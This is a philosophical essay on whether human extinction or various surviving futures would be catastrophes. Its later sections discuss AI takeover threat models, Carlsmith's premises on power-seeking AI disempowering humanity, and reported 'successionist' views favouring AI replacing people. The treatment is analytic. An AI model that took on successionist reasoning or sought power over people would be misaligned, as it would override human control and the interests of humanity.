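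On some theories, the value of a future depends partly on how welfare is distributed. Prioritarians hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person is, so a life at −10 lowers the total by more than a life at 10 raises it. If a life at 10 counts as 8 and a life at −10 as −15, the future in the example is worth 720 − 150 = 570 instead of 800.

Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, which can count against human survival. If we measure inequality by adding up the differences in welfare between every pair of people, new people can never reduce the total and in practice always increase it, so it would be best for equality if no one else were born. Arrhenius compares a population of two people, at 10 and 20, with another that has one person at 10 and 999 at 20. The sum of differences rises from 10 to 9,990, but it is hard to believe that the second population is worse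 in terms of equality. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure that corrects for population size, falls from about 0.17 to 0.0005. Arrhenius suggests counting equal pairs as good, which also favours the second population. Mogensen still finds the simple sum a credible measure. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so for them this is one consideration among several.

### Counting the animals

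In a 2018 newspaper essay, the philosopher Todd May accepted that human extinction would be a tragedy but doubted that it would be bad overall, because humans torment enormous numbers of animals and will almost certainly go on doing so, perhaps on a larger scale. He concluded that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be morally desirable.

His argument covers both the animals people farm and the wild animals they displace. Suppose that in the example, without humans, there would be a further 1,000 billion wild animals, each with a life at level 1. They would be worth 1,000 in total, more than the 800 from the human future, so total utilitarianism now favours extinction. But this is very close to the repugnant conclusion, because a huge population of barely good lives counts as better than a smaller population of better ones. If we avoid the repugnant conclusion with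 a critical level of 5, each animal contributes −4 and all of them together −4,000. The destruction of wildlife then counts strongly in humanity's favour, which is hardly easier to accept. If the lives of wild animals are worse than nothing, total utilitarianism also counts their disappearance as a gain.

Critical-level theorists could lower the level for animals, since a critical level is partly meant to reflect the value of a long, unified life, and an ant presumably has no sense of its past or future. But if the level for ants were zero, then for any number of flourishing people, a large enough number of barely contented ants would be better, which is a version of the repugnant conclusion.

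Farm animals give May's view stronger support, because there is less doubt that many of them suffer. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. Some writers think these birds have the worst lives of any farm animal, because their bodies are too heavy for their legs and they are left lying in dirty litter. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree. They note that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter, and they conclude that broiler farms do not cause suffering on a large scale. If a broiler's life is only slightly bad, then enough such lives can outweigh the best human ones on ordinary total utilitarianism, but no number of them can on a lexical view.

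May's argument also depends on how humans will affect animals in the future. People might stop farming animals this way, and Ord suggests that only our descendants could protect the biosphere when the brightening Sun threatens it in roughly a billion years. Protecting it would help animals only if their lives are good. The cause of extinction matters too, since an engineered virus that killed every human would leave most other species alive, while some other disasters would not.

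### People who would never exist

In the example, extinction harms nobody, because everyone alive lives just as well either way and people who are never born do not miss anything. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction here is not worse. Most people attracted to this view make an exception for terrible lives, because it seems clearly bad to create a child who will only suffer. They then hold the *procreation asymmetry*, the claim that adding a bad life makes an outcome worse, but adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse.

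Several philosophers have argued against the asymmetry on the grounds that it implies extinction would be an improvement in this case. The 10 billion terrible lives count as −100 and the 90 billion good ones count as zero, so the future is worth −100. Mogensen thinks this argument fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad, and people who accept the asymmetry have independent reasons to deny that.

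The reasons come from the philosopher John Broome. If adding a happy person is "neutral", that has to mean that neither the world with that person nor the world without them is better, and that the two are not exactly equal either. If they were exactly equal, adding a person at level 5 and adding the same person at level 6 would both leave the world exactly as good as before. The two results would then be equally good, though the second is better for the new person and worse for nobody. The following five outcomes involve Ana, who exists in any case, and Ben, who may not.

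| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same people exist, with more total welfare and perfect equality. If C were worse than A, B would be worse than A too, which it isn't. So C is not worse than A, even though Ana is worse off and the only other change, adding Ben, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out a loss. The same reasoning shows that a mixture of good and bad lives need not be worse than no new lives at all. The asymmetry therefore does not make extinction desirable, provided that not too many future lives would be bad.

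Greedy neutrality can cancel out gains too. E is not better than A, since it only adds a good life, and E is better than D. So D cannot be better than A, even though Ana has gained something. If humanity's survival were good for some further reason, the neutral value of billions of new lives might cancel that reason out as well. On the asymmetry, extinction in the example would plausibly be neither better nor worse than survival. Broome finds this so implausible that he rejects neutrality. Others, including the philosopher Johann Frick, are willing to give up the assumption about adding good, bad and neutral things instead.

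### Putting suffering first

Negative utilitarians hold that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, and that no amount of happiness makes up for the extra suffering. Some of Karl Popper's remarks suggest this view, though he later disowned that reading. In the example, extinction prevents at least 100 units of suffering, plus any pain the 90 billion happy people would have felt. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian ought to approve of someone who used a weapon that killed everybody instantly and painlessly.

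Simon Knutsson, who defends the view, points out that this objection overlooks animals. Human extinction would reduce suffering overall only if it did not leave more wild animals to suffer, so the view implies that the end of *all* sentient life would be better, which is no easier to accept. Knutsson's main reply is that rival theories have similar implications. Total utilitarians, for example, should approve of killing everyone if that made room for happier beings. He may be right that total utilitarianism is no better off, but that does not make what his own view implies about Smart's weapon any easier to believe.

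David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) by comparing a life with never existing. He thinks pain is bad and pleasure is good for somebody who exists. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Being born therefore has disadvantages but no real advantages. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that it is always better not to be born, and that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious beings. On this view, all 100 billion lives in the example count against survival, including the happy ones.

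Many philosophers reject Benatar's claims about absent pains and pleasures. Mogensen argues that Benatar's conclusion would not follow even if they were true, because the argument again assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing makes a bad thing. We can see this by comparing two lives, each with two periods. In the mild life, a person's welfare is 1 in both periods, and they feel no pain. In the mixed life, it is 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. Benatar accepts that a life without any pain is no worse than never existing. The mixed life seems better for the person than the mild one, since the extra happiness more than makes up for a little pain. So the mixed life cannot be worse than never existing either. To reject this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be in your interest to accept some pain at one time for greater happiness at another.

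### Achievement, and keeping what we have

The theories discussed so far all judge the future by how well individuals fare. Perfectionists think that excellence in art, science or politics is valuable in itself, apart from any happiness it brings. Parfit suggested that perfectionists should regard extinction as especially bad, because humanity's greatest achievements probably lie ahead. That follows if only the very best achievements count, or if achievements simply add up.

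Thomas Hurka, who developed the best-known modern version of perfectionism, thinks averaging is more plausible for excellence than for welfare. Mogensen's example is the film director Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been greater as a whole if he had stopped in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. Similarly, a long, comfortable but mediocre future could lower the average set by earlier generations, even though no achievement is bad in itself. The first proof of a theorem also matters more than the tenth, and a civilisation that lasts long enough could have nothing left to achieve for the first time.

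A perfectionist who dislikes this conclusion can refuse to average. A harder problem is that Hurka's theory defines excellence as the full development of human nature, which may change. In *The Time Machine*, H. G. Wells imagines our descendants evolving into small, childlike creatures with little curiosity or intelligence. These creatures might fully develop their own nature, so the theory seems to imply that nothing regrettable has happened. Mogensen regards this problem as unresolved.

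G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism on which we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. You might refuse to swap a painting you love for a slightly better one. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, applies this idea to our species. In contrast to the view that we should maximise the number of happy lives, he argues that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. If so, we should care that it continues. This would explain why many people want humanity to last for ages but do not want as many people as possible at any one time. On this view, extinction would be the loss of one very valuable thing, and the loss would be no greater if the future held 10¹⁶ people instead of 100 billion.

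On this view, extinction is bad only if humanity is worth preserving on the whole. Cohen did not think we should preserve unjust institutions just because they are valuable in some respects. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. If other species are also worth preserving, conservatives have a further reason for doubt, because humanity is the greatest threat to them. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out at least as fast as in the great mass extinctions. Frick can answer that humanity's capacity for moral thought is part of what makes it valuable, and that people can still use that capacity to change. But Mogensen thinks that if the future held so much misery that even total utilitarianism recommended extinction, that would be good evidence that humanity was not worth preserving.

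It is also unclear what we would be conserving. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick gives no positive account of what humanity's survival consists in, and that people tend to build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. Someone who values humanity as it is now might say humanity had ended if our descendants were radically altered, even if their lives were far better than ours. And if Frick combines his view with the procreation asymmetry, he has to explain why greedy neutrality does not cancel out the value of humanity's survival.

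### What the living lose

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react if you learned that you would live to old age but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but humanity is dying out. He expects that many people would despair and find much of what they do pointless, such as working on a cure for cancer that was still decades away, and perhaps even writing a novel. If he is right, what we value now depends far more than we realise on there being people after us.

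So the stipulation that nobody alive is any worse off may be impossible to meet if people know what is coming. The loss would be real, but limited to the lives of those who knew. A sudden, unforeseen extinction would not make anyone despair, so Scheffler's critics can say that his thought experiment shows only that the news of extinction would be bad. Scheffler answers that people want the things they value to last, and do not just want to believe that they will. This answer brings him close to Cohen and Frick.

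James Lenman argues in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that only personal reasons can justify wanting humanity to last longer. Humanity will die out eventually, so some generation has to be the last. Lenman thinks that if we look at history from outside time, and accept that the number of people doesn't matter, it is hard to say why a later end would be better, since history has no natural course that an early end would interrupt. But from their own standpoint, people have good reasons to care about their children and about not being the last generation. A total utilitarian will reply that numbers do matter, so a later end is better because more good lives come before it. Lenman's argument has no force against someone who believes this, but it does show how much the usual case for survival depends on that belief.

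### Taking risks with the future

The example so far assumes that we know what the future will hold, but human survival could turn out wonderfully or produce suffering on a vast scale. Two people who agree on the theory of value and on every probability can still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates this with four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of very happy human life, and the long futures have ten billion people alive at a time for a billion years.

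| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

Survival has a much higher expected value than extinction. The long happy future contributes about 10¹⁴ and the miserable one subtracts only about 10¹², while extinction is worth 10⁴. But Pettigrew thinks it can be reasonable to give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does. Suppose a birdwatcher gets equal pleasure from each new species. She might still prefer a trip on which she is sure to see 49 to one with an even chance of 100 or none, though the second has the higher expected value.

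Lara Buchak developed the decision theory that Pettigrew uses. To value a gamble, you start with the value of its worst possible outcome, then add a weighted amount for each gain in value from one outcome to the next best. Expected value theory multiplies each gain by the probability *p* of doing at least that well, while Buchak multiplies it by *r*(*p*), a function that represents your attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, any *k* above 1 makes you cautious. At *k* = 1.5, the even chance of 100 species is worth about the same to you as 35 for certain.

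If *k* = 2, the weight on the long happy future falls from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, so its contribution drops to roughly 10⁹. The weight on the miserable future doubles, so that future subtracts about 2 × 10¹². The mediocre future's 10¹¹ is too small to offset this, and extinction ranks higher. Mogensen calculates that this happens whenever *k* is greater than about 1.38, which is only moderately cautious. Pettigrew imagines charities that make extinction slightly more or less likely, and finds that anyone with *k* above 1.5 should donate to the one that works for a quiet end to humanity. He does not say whether we should accept this conclusion or treat it as a refutation of the moral theory behind it.

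Someone who isn't cautious may wonder why this should concern them. Pettigrew answers that we should not impose our own taste for risk on other people. He describes eight roped climbers on a dangerous mountain. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back, but the leader has no time to ask. He thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Mogensen objects that this principle is about respecting people, not about which outcomes are better. The principle is also hard to extend to people who may never exist. To judge a gamble from someone's point of view, we need to know how well off they would be in each outcome, and there is no answer for outcomes in which they don't exist.

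Mogensen also argues that the model makes extinction look too safe by assuming that a world without humans is free of risk. Animals would still live in that world, and if badly designed AI had killed us, machines might go on to do things we cannot predict. Cautious people should also take account of how much welfare there is elsewhere in the universe.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose *k* = 2, and you can either add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. The gamble is worth 1 + 3 × 0.5² = 1.75, so you prefer the certain 2. Now suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the world's existing welfare is 0, a 60% chance that it is 5 and a 20% chance that it is 10. Applying the same rule to the final totals gives 5.40 for the certain 2 and 5.57 for the gamble, so you now prefer the gamble. The total is uncertain whichever option you choose, and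 the gamble's extra uncertainty matters little compared with the uncertainty you already had.

Mogensen then gives the universe beyond Earth a 60% chance of containing no welfare, a 20% chance of containing 10²⁵ and a 20% chance of containing −10²⁵. When this is added to Pettigrew's model, survival is better for whole-number values of *k* up to 21. This limit comes mostly from the cases in which the rest of the universe is terrible, since very cautious people give those the most weight. In those cases, caution reduces the weight of a happy human future, relative to a miserable one, by a factor of about 0.8ᵏ⁻¹. Because the happy future is a hundred times more likely, survival remains better until that factor falls to around one in a hundred, just after *k* = 21. That degree of caution is extreme, since someone who had it and valued every dollar equally would give up an even chance of $100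 million for a certain $50.

Mogensen admits that his probabilities are crude. Someone who was almost certain that the rest of the universe is empty would end up much closer to Pettigrew's result, so the two now disagree partly about astronomy. Both calculations also depend on the assumption that welfare adds up across lives. The table below shows what each theory implies about the earlier example of a future with 100 billion people, leaving out animals and attitudes to risk.

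| Theory | Is painless extinction worse than survival? | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes, if future welfare is positive overall | 800, and proportionally more for a larger future |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Only if average future welfare is above the critical level | 300 if the level is 5; a gain of 100 if it is 9 |
| Average utilitarianism | Only if future people would raise the average | One point if the average so far is 6 |
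| Prioritarianism | Yes, in this example | 570 with the weights used above |
| Equality, as a sum of differences | No, it is better in this one respect | A gain that grows with the number of unequal pairs |
| Procreation asymmetry | Plausibly neither better nor worse | None that the theory defines |
| Negative utilitarianism | No, it is better | A gain of at least 100 |
| Benatar's anti-natalism | No, it is better | A gain, since all 100 billion people avoid the harm of being born |
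| Perfectionism | Yes if achievements add up; perhaps not if they average | Depends on what people would still achieve |
| Conservatism (Cohen, Frick) | Yes, if humanity is valuable on the whole | One irreplaceable thing, however many lives it would have contained |
| Scheffler | Yes, for people now alive | Much of what gives their lives a point |
| Lenman | Not from an impersonal standpoint; yes from ours | Whatever the last generations would suffer or miss |

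## Which surviving futures would count as catastrophes

Intelligent life could survive in a stagnant future, a future of machines, a pleasant but unambitious future or a future full of suffering. Whether each of these counts as a catastrophe depends on a different value judgement.

### A comfortable plateau

Suppose technology stops advancing a little above its present level, and people remain healthy, free and fairly content until the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Bostrom calls this kind of stagnation "plateauing". On his account, people would miss out on far more efficient uses of matter and energy, and on the far greater supply of both in space.

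Bostrom estimates that biological humans spread across the reachable universe could live at least 10³⁴ years in total, compared with 10¹⁸ for a population of a billion that stays on Earth, so the plateau yields about one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible. Someone who adds up welfare and expects most lives to be good must therefore think the plateau nearly as bad as extinction tomorrow. This holds even if settling space is very unlikely, because a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁴ years is worth 10²⁸ years in expectation, ten billion times as much as the plateau.

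For people who don't add up welfare, the loss may be small or doubtful. If only average welfare matters, the plateau is worse only if settlers in space would have lived better lives, as Bostrom thinks they might. If humanity's continuation is what matters, as Frick holds, the plateau secures it for a billion years, and the objection is that nobody could leave when the Earth became uninhabitable. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics on a commitment to humanity's future as a shared project. Justice, art and family life are part of that project and could all flourish on a plateau, but its "potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge" might not.

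Some people would even welcome the plateau. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that on certain environmentalist or suffering-focused views, settling other star systems might be a moral catastrophe however people divided them, and the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve. Whether the plateau counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on whether good lives that are never lived count as a loss.

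Bostrom argues that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely civilisation is to leave it, either by reaching technological maturity or by collapsing. To make the plateau permanent, something would have to hold technology in place, and his example is a world regime that uses universal surveillance and drugs that act on the brain. Someone who would accept a modest, contented society for ever might still object to such a regime.

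### Machines in place of people

An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If machines replaced us, our extinction would be terminal but might not be final. Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, and that extinction seems different because nobody will come after them. Whether a world of machines is a catastrophe therefore depends on whether machines can be our successors.

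One reason to say no is that they might not be conscious. Bostrom's wealthy world of unconscious machines is the extreme case, but he also describes intermediate ones. A future might contain much less consciousness than a better use of resources would have produced, or a vast number of minds far less happy than they could have been. It might also contain enormous numbers of very happy minds but lack some other crucial ingredient.

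Whether a machine must be conscious for its life to go well is a question about value, and the answer depends on what wellbeing is. Whether a given machine is conscious is a separate question of fact, which perhaps nobody can answer at present. Moorhouse and MacAskill list the three main accounts of wellbeing. On hedonism, only conscious experience matters, so an unconscious machine has no wellbeing. On an objective list theory, goods such as knowledge and friendship also matter, and it is debatable whether a machine that felt nothing could have them. On preference-satisfactionism, wellbeing consists in getting what you want, so a civilisation of unconscious machines might be doing very well if such machines can want things in the relevant sense. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he has been studying how consciousness, the capacity for welfare and moral standing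 are related. People who disagree about that could classify the same machine civilisation in opposite ways.

A takeover by unconscious machines need not be a catastrophe, even if the machines have no welfare themselves. For Greaves, what matters most fundamentally is that many beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future, and she notes that unconscious machines could in principle create them. Conversely, the survival of our species doesn't guarantee a good future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an AI that takes power from humanity, creates a future of almost no value and conserves a population of *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. The essay counts this as an existential catastrophe even though humans have not gone extinct.

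Even if the machines are conscious and flourishing, people disagree about whether they should replace us, and this disagreement has recently become public. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", which the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. The article calls for a new humanism to stop the "AI successionists" from winning. Its newsletter version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, explains that a worthy successor would be an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain just a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

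It is hard to tell how common the successionist view is. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* calls it wildly popular in Silicon Valley and quotes the technology critic Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". This is weak evidence about the whole industry, because the people Lanier meets may not be representative.

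The best argument for machine successors starts from a premise that many of their opponents share, that it makes no moral difference what a mind is made of. If machines could also live much better lives than we do, a future full of them would contain more of what matters. Greaves and Bostrom accept that our descendants could belong to another species without loss. Bostrom goes further and says that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

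One way to resist this argument is to deny that only value matters. Someone who shares Cohen's conservatism can want to keep humanity without claiming that the machines' lives would be worse than ours. Another way is to hold that human values are distinctively important. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society that gives digital beings full voting rights. Because digital beings multiply faster than people, they soon hold most of the votes and control society. If human values are distinctively important, this future might lose almost everything worthwhile, even though nobody used force. But if digital beings matter as much as we do, a future in which people treat them as property might be just as bad.

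Whether replacement by machines would be a catastrophe also depends on what would happen otherwise. In *Human extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça consider a future in which the Earth becomes uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They propose building silicon-based successors, trained to have human-like dispositions instead of carrying copies of particular people's minds. The philosopher Walter Glannon asked in reply whether value could emerge from creating such beings. If it could, even a conservative might prefer them to nothing, since no human beings would be left to replace. The successionists' proposal is much harder to accept because humanity could otherwise continue.

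### A pleasant future far below the best

Even a future in which humans stay in charge and things go well might count as a catastrophe, absurd as that seems. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to live as they like if they harm nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. Bostrom counts a future as dismally flawed if it realises only a small part of the value it could have had, and on some theories that is true of common-sense utopia.

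Moorhouse and MacAskill measure what fraction of the possible value a future achieves on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Gambles between these two outcomes define the values in between. For example, a future is worth less than 0.5 if a 50/50 gamble between extinction and the best feasible future would be better than having that future for certain. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and a "eutopia" if more than 0.9.

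By this test, most people would probably first judge common-sense utopia to be mostly great. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the intuition that a 0.1% chance of even the best possible future, with extinction otherwise, would not be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. But we could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, and common-sense utopia occupies a single solar system. As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the value of common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on a theory of this kind and 0.8 on theories that limit how good a future can be.

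The utopia might fall short in ways other than size. Its inhabitants might have lives full of friendship and achievement when only conscious bliss matters, or they might have chosen bliss when achievement was what mattered. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as societies now ban most recreational drugs. People might not notice these failures, since none of them need make anyone unhappy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people in earlier societies, sometimes even the victims, often failed to see that slavery or the subjugation of women was wrong.

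They use a simple model to show why a single flaw could matter so much. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than 999 out of 1,000 others is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that.

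The result depends on multiplying the factors. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.07 if we multiply the scores and 0.74 if we average them. Multiplying is plausible for some pairs of goods, because a vast population adds nothing if its members' lives are empty. It is less plausible for others, because a happy, free and peaceful society whose members were all rather alike would surely keep more than a tenth of its value. How far one good can make up for the lack of another is a question about value, and anyone using the model has to assume an answer.

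Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more general argument by going through the main kinds of theory. They call a theory "fussy" if few likely futures would be mostly great according to it and "easygoing" if many would. Theories on which value grows with resources are fussy, because a mostly great future would require using nearly all available resources in close to the best possible way. Most theories that limit the value of the future are fussy too. The exceptions set a low limit and let good things cancel out bad ones before applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these theories may imply that extinction is better than survival, since a tiny chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a very good one.

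Their scale, however, assumes that people evaluate gambles by expected value, so anyone who prefers a certain common-sense utopia to an even gamble on the best future must value the utopia at more than 0.5. That does not follow under Buchak's theory of risk. Suppose a cautious person thinks the best future is three times as good as the utopia. With Buchak's weighting function at *k* = 2, an even chance of the best future is worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 of the utopia, so she prefers the utopia even though she thinks it has only a third of the best possible value. Reluctance to gamble with a wonderful future is therefore weak evidence that it is close to the best.

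If value grows with resources, common-sense utopia falls very far short of what was possible, though it need not be a bad place. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best must be barren or hollow, since our own world with all the harm removed might be worth no more than that. Such a future would count as a catastrophe only because of what people had missed, not because they were miserable. How demanding the standard should be depends mainly on whether a future can be good enough that further improvements matter little. Many people believe it can, but the theories that agree with them have the awkward implications described above.

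### Futures with vast suffering

A suffering risk is the risk of a future with suffering on a vast scale. Bostrom's framework has no separate category for such futures. The highest level on his severity scale, "crushing", covers both death and a ruined life. He adds in a note that on some theories of value there are states much worse than death, so one could extend the scale to "hellish severity", but he says he will not explore this.

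This means that permanent torture and painless extinction count equally as existential catastrophes, so an action can make existential catastrophe less likely and still make the future worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a hellish future −1,000. A policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raises the chance of a hellish future by 0.2 points, so a good future becomes 0.8 points more likely. The higher chance of a good future adds 0.8 to expected value, but the higher chance of a hellish one subtracts 2, so the policy lowers expected value by 1.2 even though it reduces existential risk.

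Total utilitarians and negative utilitarians agree that a future with nothing but misery would be worse than extinction. They disagree about mixed futures because they disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Suppose 99 out of every 100 lives are good and the other is as bad as each of those is good. If suffering and happiness have equal weight, each hundred lives contribute 98 units of value. If suffering has 100 times the weight, they contribute −1, and extinction would be better. For a negative utilitarian, one bad life in a billion would be enough to make extinction better, even though such a future might look very like common-sense utopia to nearly everyone living in it.

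Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is any limit to how bad a future can be, because any dystopia would be worse if it were twice as large. People who agree, but think there is a limit to how good a future can be, may have to give great weight to suffering risks. In one of their illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000. A one in 10,000 chance of the worst future would then offset a near-certainty of the best.

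A future could contain vast suffering without anyone being cruel. Bostrom remarks that if relieving the suffering of wild animals is an important value, a civilisation that reached technological maturity and did nothing for them could count as a flawed realization. Settling other planets might add to the suffering if people took ecosystems with them. Someone with this concern could be relieved by the plateau, while a total utilitarian who thought most animal and human lives good would think it lost nearly all the value the future could have had.

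### A value judgement inside a probability estimate

Forecasters of existential risk have to take a position on which surviving futures count as catastrophes, even when their forecasts look like predictions about technology. Carlsmith's well-known estimate of the risk from AI, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), involves such a value judgement. He divided the argument that AI systems will seize power, with catastrophic results, into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

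| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than attractive-looking systems that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
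| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first five premises are forecasts, and together they give a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI. With the sixth included, the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

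Carlsmith admits of the last premise, "I haven't thought about this one very much", and says only that an unintended and permanent loss of human power seems very likely to be disastrous for the value of the future. He also describes how somebody might reject the premise. They might think that intelligent systems tend to converge on the same goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right. Carlsmith doubts this. If you program a system to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. Somebody might also be optimistic because the systems might be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want or share some of our values. Whether they would is partly a question of fact, but these possibilities support optimism only if the machines' pleasure or satisfied preferences would make the future good.

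Someone who thought so might give the last premise a probability of 50%, reducing the overall estimate to 2.7%. A committed successionist who gave it 10% would get 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, without disputing anything he says about technology, companies or governments. For people who share his values, the last premise hardly matters, because his result ranges from about 1% to 40% depending on whether the estimates for the premises are low or high.

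Carlsmith's wording also limits the premise to a loss of power that people did not intend. He does not think humans have a deep right to rule over the systems they build, and he allows that sharing power with AI may eventually be the right course, but he wants humanity to choose it knowingly. Someone who cares only about outcomes would not consider an accidental handover bad in itself, and would have to ask whether it leads to a worse future than a deliberate one.

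The estimates also depend on what "disempowerment" means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses three senses of the word distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. If losing power means only that machines make most of the important decisions, it is more likely to happen and less likely to be a disaster. A forecaster who uses the word in that sense should raise the fifth probability and lower the sixth.

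## Bostrom's argument that moral doubt is itself a source of risk

Carlsmith gave his last premise a probability, just as he did the other five, although it is partly about value. Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a general argument for treating doubts about value in this way. He argues that people can face an existential risk even when they know exactly what will happen, because they may not know whether it would be bad. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

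1. If we cannot tell whether something is safe, it is risky in the sense that matters for our decisions.
2. This is true of moral doubt as well as doubt about the facts.
3. So if we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, we face an existential risk, even if the outcome would in fact be harmless.

### The cave, the lost species and the genie

Bostrom supports the first premise with the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. He thinks it rational to avoid the cave if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit, so the mere possibility of a lion does not settle the matter. In a blizzard, shelter might be well worth a one in a thousand chance of meeting a lion.

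To support the second premise, Bostrom imagines an event that would reduce biodiversity but have no other significant consequences, and would not affect humans or any other being that matters morally. For example, a rare moss might die out and a more common one take over its role completely. Even if we know all the relevant facts, we may still be unsure whether biodiversity has final value (value for its own sake), and so whether the event would be bad. Bostrom concludes that if we are unsure whether it would be bad, and sure that it would not be good, we have reason to prefer that it not happen and perhaps reason to prevent it. He thinks it is clear that people should take moral uncertainty into account, but he leaves open exactly how.

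A blog post, *practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), makes the same argument with the example of a driver who speeds round blind corners. The driver will probably hit nobody, but speeding is still wrong because he might. Similarly, somebody who thinks killing animals for food is probably fine should admit that it might be wrong and, if so, about as serious as murder.

Bostrom illustrates his conclusion with a fully reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everybody agreed on what to wish for, humanity would still face an existential risk, because it might choose a future that looks best but is in fact dismally flawed. For example, people might ask for a galaxy of simple, contented minds when understanding and achievement were what mattered most. This is purely a case of moral doubt only if we suppose that they know in full detail what that future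 would be like.

The genie is more worrying than the cave because people living in the future they wished for might never discover that they had chosen badly, whereas a walker who is wrong about the lion soon finds out. They might have exactly the values that led to the choice, and nothing that happened to them would count as evidence against it.

### Why extinction is a harder case than biodiversity

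The biodiversity case depends on Bostrom's condition that the event would certainly not be good, which leaves only two possibilities.

| | If biodiversity has final value | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The species survives | Better | Equally good |
| The species dies out | Worse | Equally good |

Survival is better if biodiversity has final value and no worse if it does not, so in decision-theoretic terms it dominates. We do not need to know how likely it is that biodiversity has such value, or how much. Even a 1% credence gives us some reason to prefer survival.

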